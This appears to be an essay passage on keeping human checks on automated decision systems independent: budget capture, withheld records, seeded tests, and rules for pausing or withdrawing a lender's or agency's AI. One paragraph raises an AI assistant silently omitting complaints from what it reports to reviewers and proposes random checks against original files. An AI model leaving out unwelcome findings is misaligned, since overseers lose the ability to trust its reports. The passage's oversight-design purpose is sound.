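A check is captured when the body it is supposed to restrain controls what it can do. Capture is often easiest to see in the budget. By February 2026, the US Department of Defense office set up to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in post. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the congressional auditors at GAO, adds that the same chief officer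 is responsible for developing AI across the department and overseeing its responsible use. The empty posts may reflect difficulty in hiring, and it can be useful for overseers to work close to developers, but an officer with both jobs has an obvious reason to fill the development posts first.

An organisation funds its own internal checks, so a test should establish whether managers can cut that funding after an unwelcome finding. The lender could fix its reviewers' budget for three years and require the minority-elected directors' consent to reduce it. Reviewers should also be able to get their next promotion without returning to the credit department.

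Control of information is harder to spot. During Robodebt, the department under investigation chose which legal advice the Ombudsman saw. In September 2026, congressional auditors reported that agencies had withheld records the auditors needed to check data safeguards at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The auditors also said that two agencies had disputed their authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). Because the agencies refused openly, the auditors at least knew that something was missing.

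Reviewers may get no warning when an AI system leaves something out. If they search past complaints through the lender's assistant, they should regularly pick 20 original files at random and compare them with what it reports. A tester can also plant a complaint that would embarrass management and check whether it appears in the board's summary.

The last sign of a weak check is that it needs management's consent to publish. The lender's reviewer, like an ombudsman, should be able to publish over management's objection after giving it perhaps two weeks to ask for corrections. If a check has published nothing unwelcome for years, it may be failing, or the organisation may simply be well run. Seeded cases can help show which is true, as long as someone outside the organisation places them.

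### When to pause or withdraw the system

In 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies to have a plan for suspending any high-impact AI that did not perform adequately until they had fixed it. If they could not properly reduce its risks, they had to stop using it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Others had reclassified their systems.

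Reclassification may be correct, but it lets an agency escape the rule without changing the system. Under IRS policy, those in charge of AI governance can override an official who decides that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact. OMB also required agencies to publish such decisions and any waivers, with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* mentions annual certification of waivers and a power to revoke them. An organisation writing its own rule should copy the annual certification, because otherwise a temporary exception can last as long as the system.

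The triggers should be specific enough that people can't argue about whether one has occurred. For the lender they might be:

- reviewers fail two seeded tests in a row
- the lender confirms a fault that has wrongly refused more than 50 people and does not stop those refusals within a week
- more than a tenth of successful objectors wait over 60 days for their remedy
- the lender denies a reviewer or an ombudsman the records or test copy they are entitled to

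Two failed tests are better evidence than one that a check doesn't work, because sound checks sometimes fail by chance. With 50 wrong refusals in each test, the claim that reviewers catch 80 per cent fails if they catch 34 or fewer. Reviewers who do catch 80 per cent would still fail about 3 per cent of tests, and over four tests a year they would have a 12 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If each failure led to an immediate second test with fresh cases, their chance of failing both during the year would be about 0.4 per cent. Reviewers who catch only 60 per cent would fail both about 82 per cent of the time. Each test takes 100 hours if reviewers spend an hour on each of the 50 wrong and 50 sound cases, so a small lender might test once a year or share the work with others.

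Some triggers can be automatic. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking whether a system suspends itself when uncertainty or risk passes a preset threshold. This spares an employee from confronting her manager, but it catches only what the software can measure. The software that counts part-time wages as zero may register no uncertainty, so people also need to be able to start a pause. At the lender, the independent reviewer or an ombudsman could do so alone. Two directors could do so together if minority shareholders had elected at least one of them. Refused applicants could do so by petition, with signatures from 100 of them or from 1 per cent of those refused in a year.

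### Limits on obstruction

A competitor could organise 100 signatures to start a pause, and a director might threaten one to win an unrelated concession. Anyone who starts a pause should have to give written reasons that name the fault and include an example others can reproduce. The lender would publish the reasons without customers' details. The pause would end after 14 days unless an outside panel extended it or ended it sooner, and nobody could start another on the same ground without new evidence. If the lender withheld records the panel needed, the 14 days would stop running until it handed them over, so that it couldn't just wait for the pause to end.

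How much a pause disrupts also depends on which parts of the system stop. The lender could keep approving loans automatically and send only the refusals to staff. At 10,000 refusals a year, a two-week pause would send them about 385 applications, or 96 hours of work at 15 minutes each. That is manageable for a false alarm and would give a blackmailer little leverage. Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave thousands of people without money, so a pause there should stop only cuts and debt collection. Staff should rehearse the pause before launch, because an organisation that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand will avoid ever using it.

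Permanently withdrawing the system needs a higher threshold, because it can waste years of work and an improved version might treat people better than the old manual process did. The lender's rule could require a board vote on withdrawal if the same fault returns after two repairs. The board would receive the reviewer's unedited report before voting. If it kept the system, it would have to publish its reasons and send them to the regulator.
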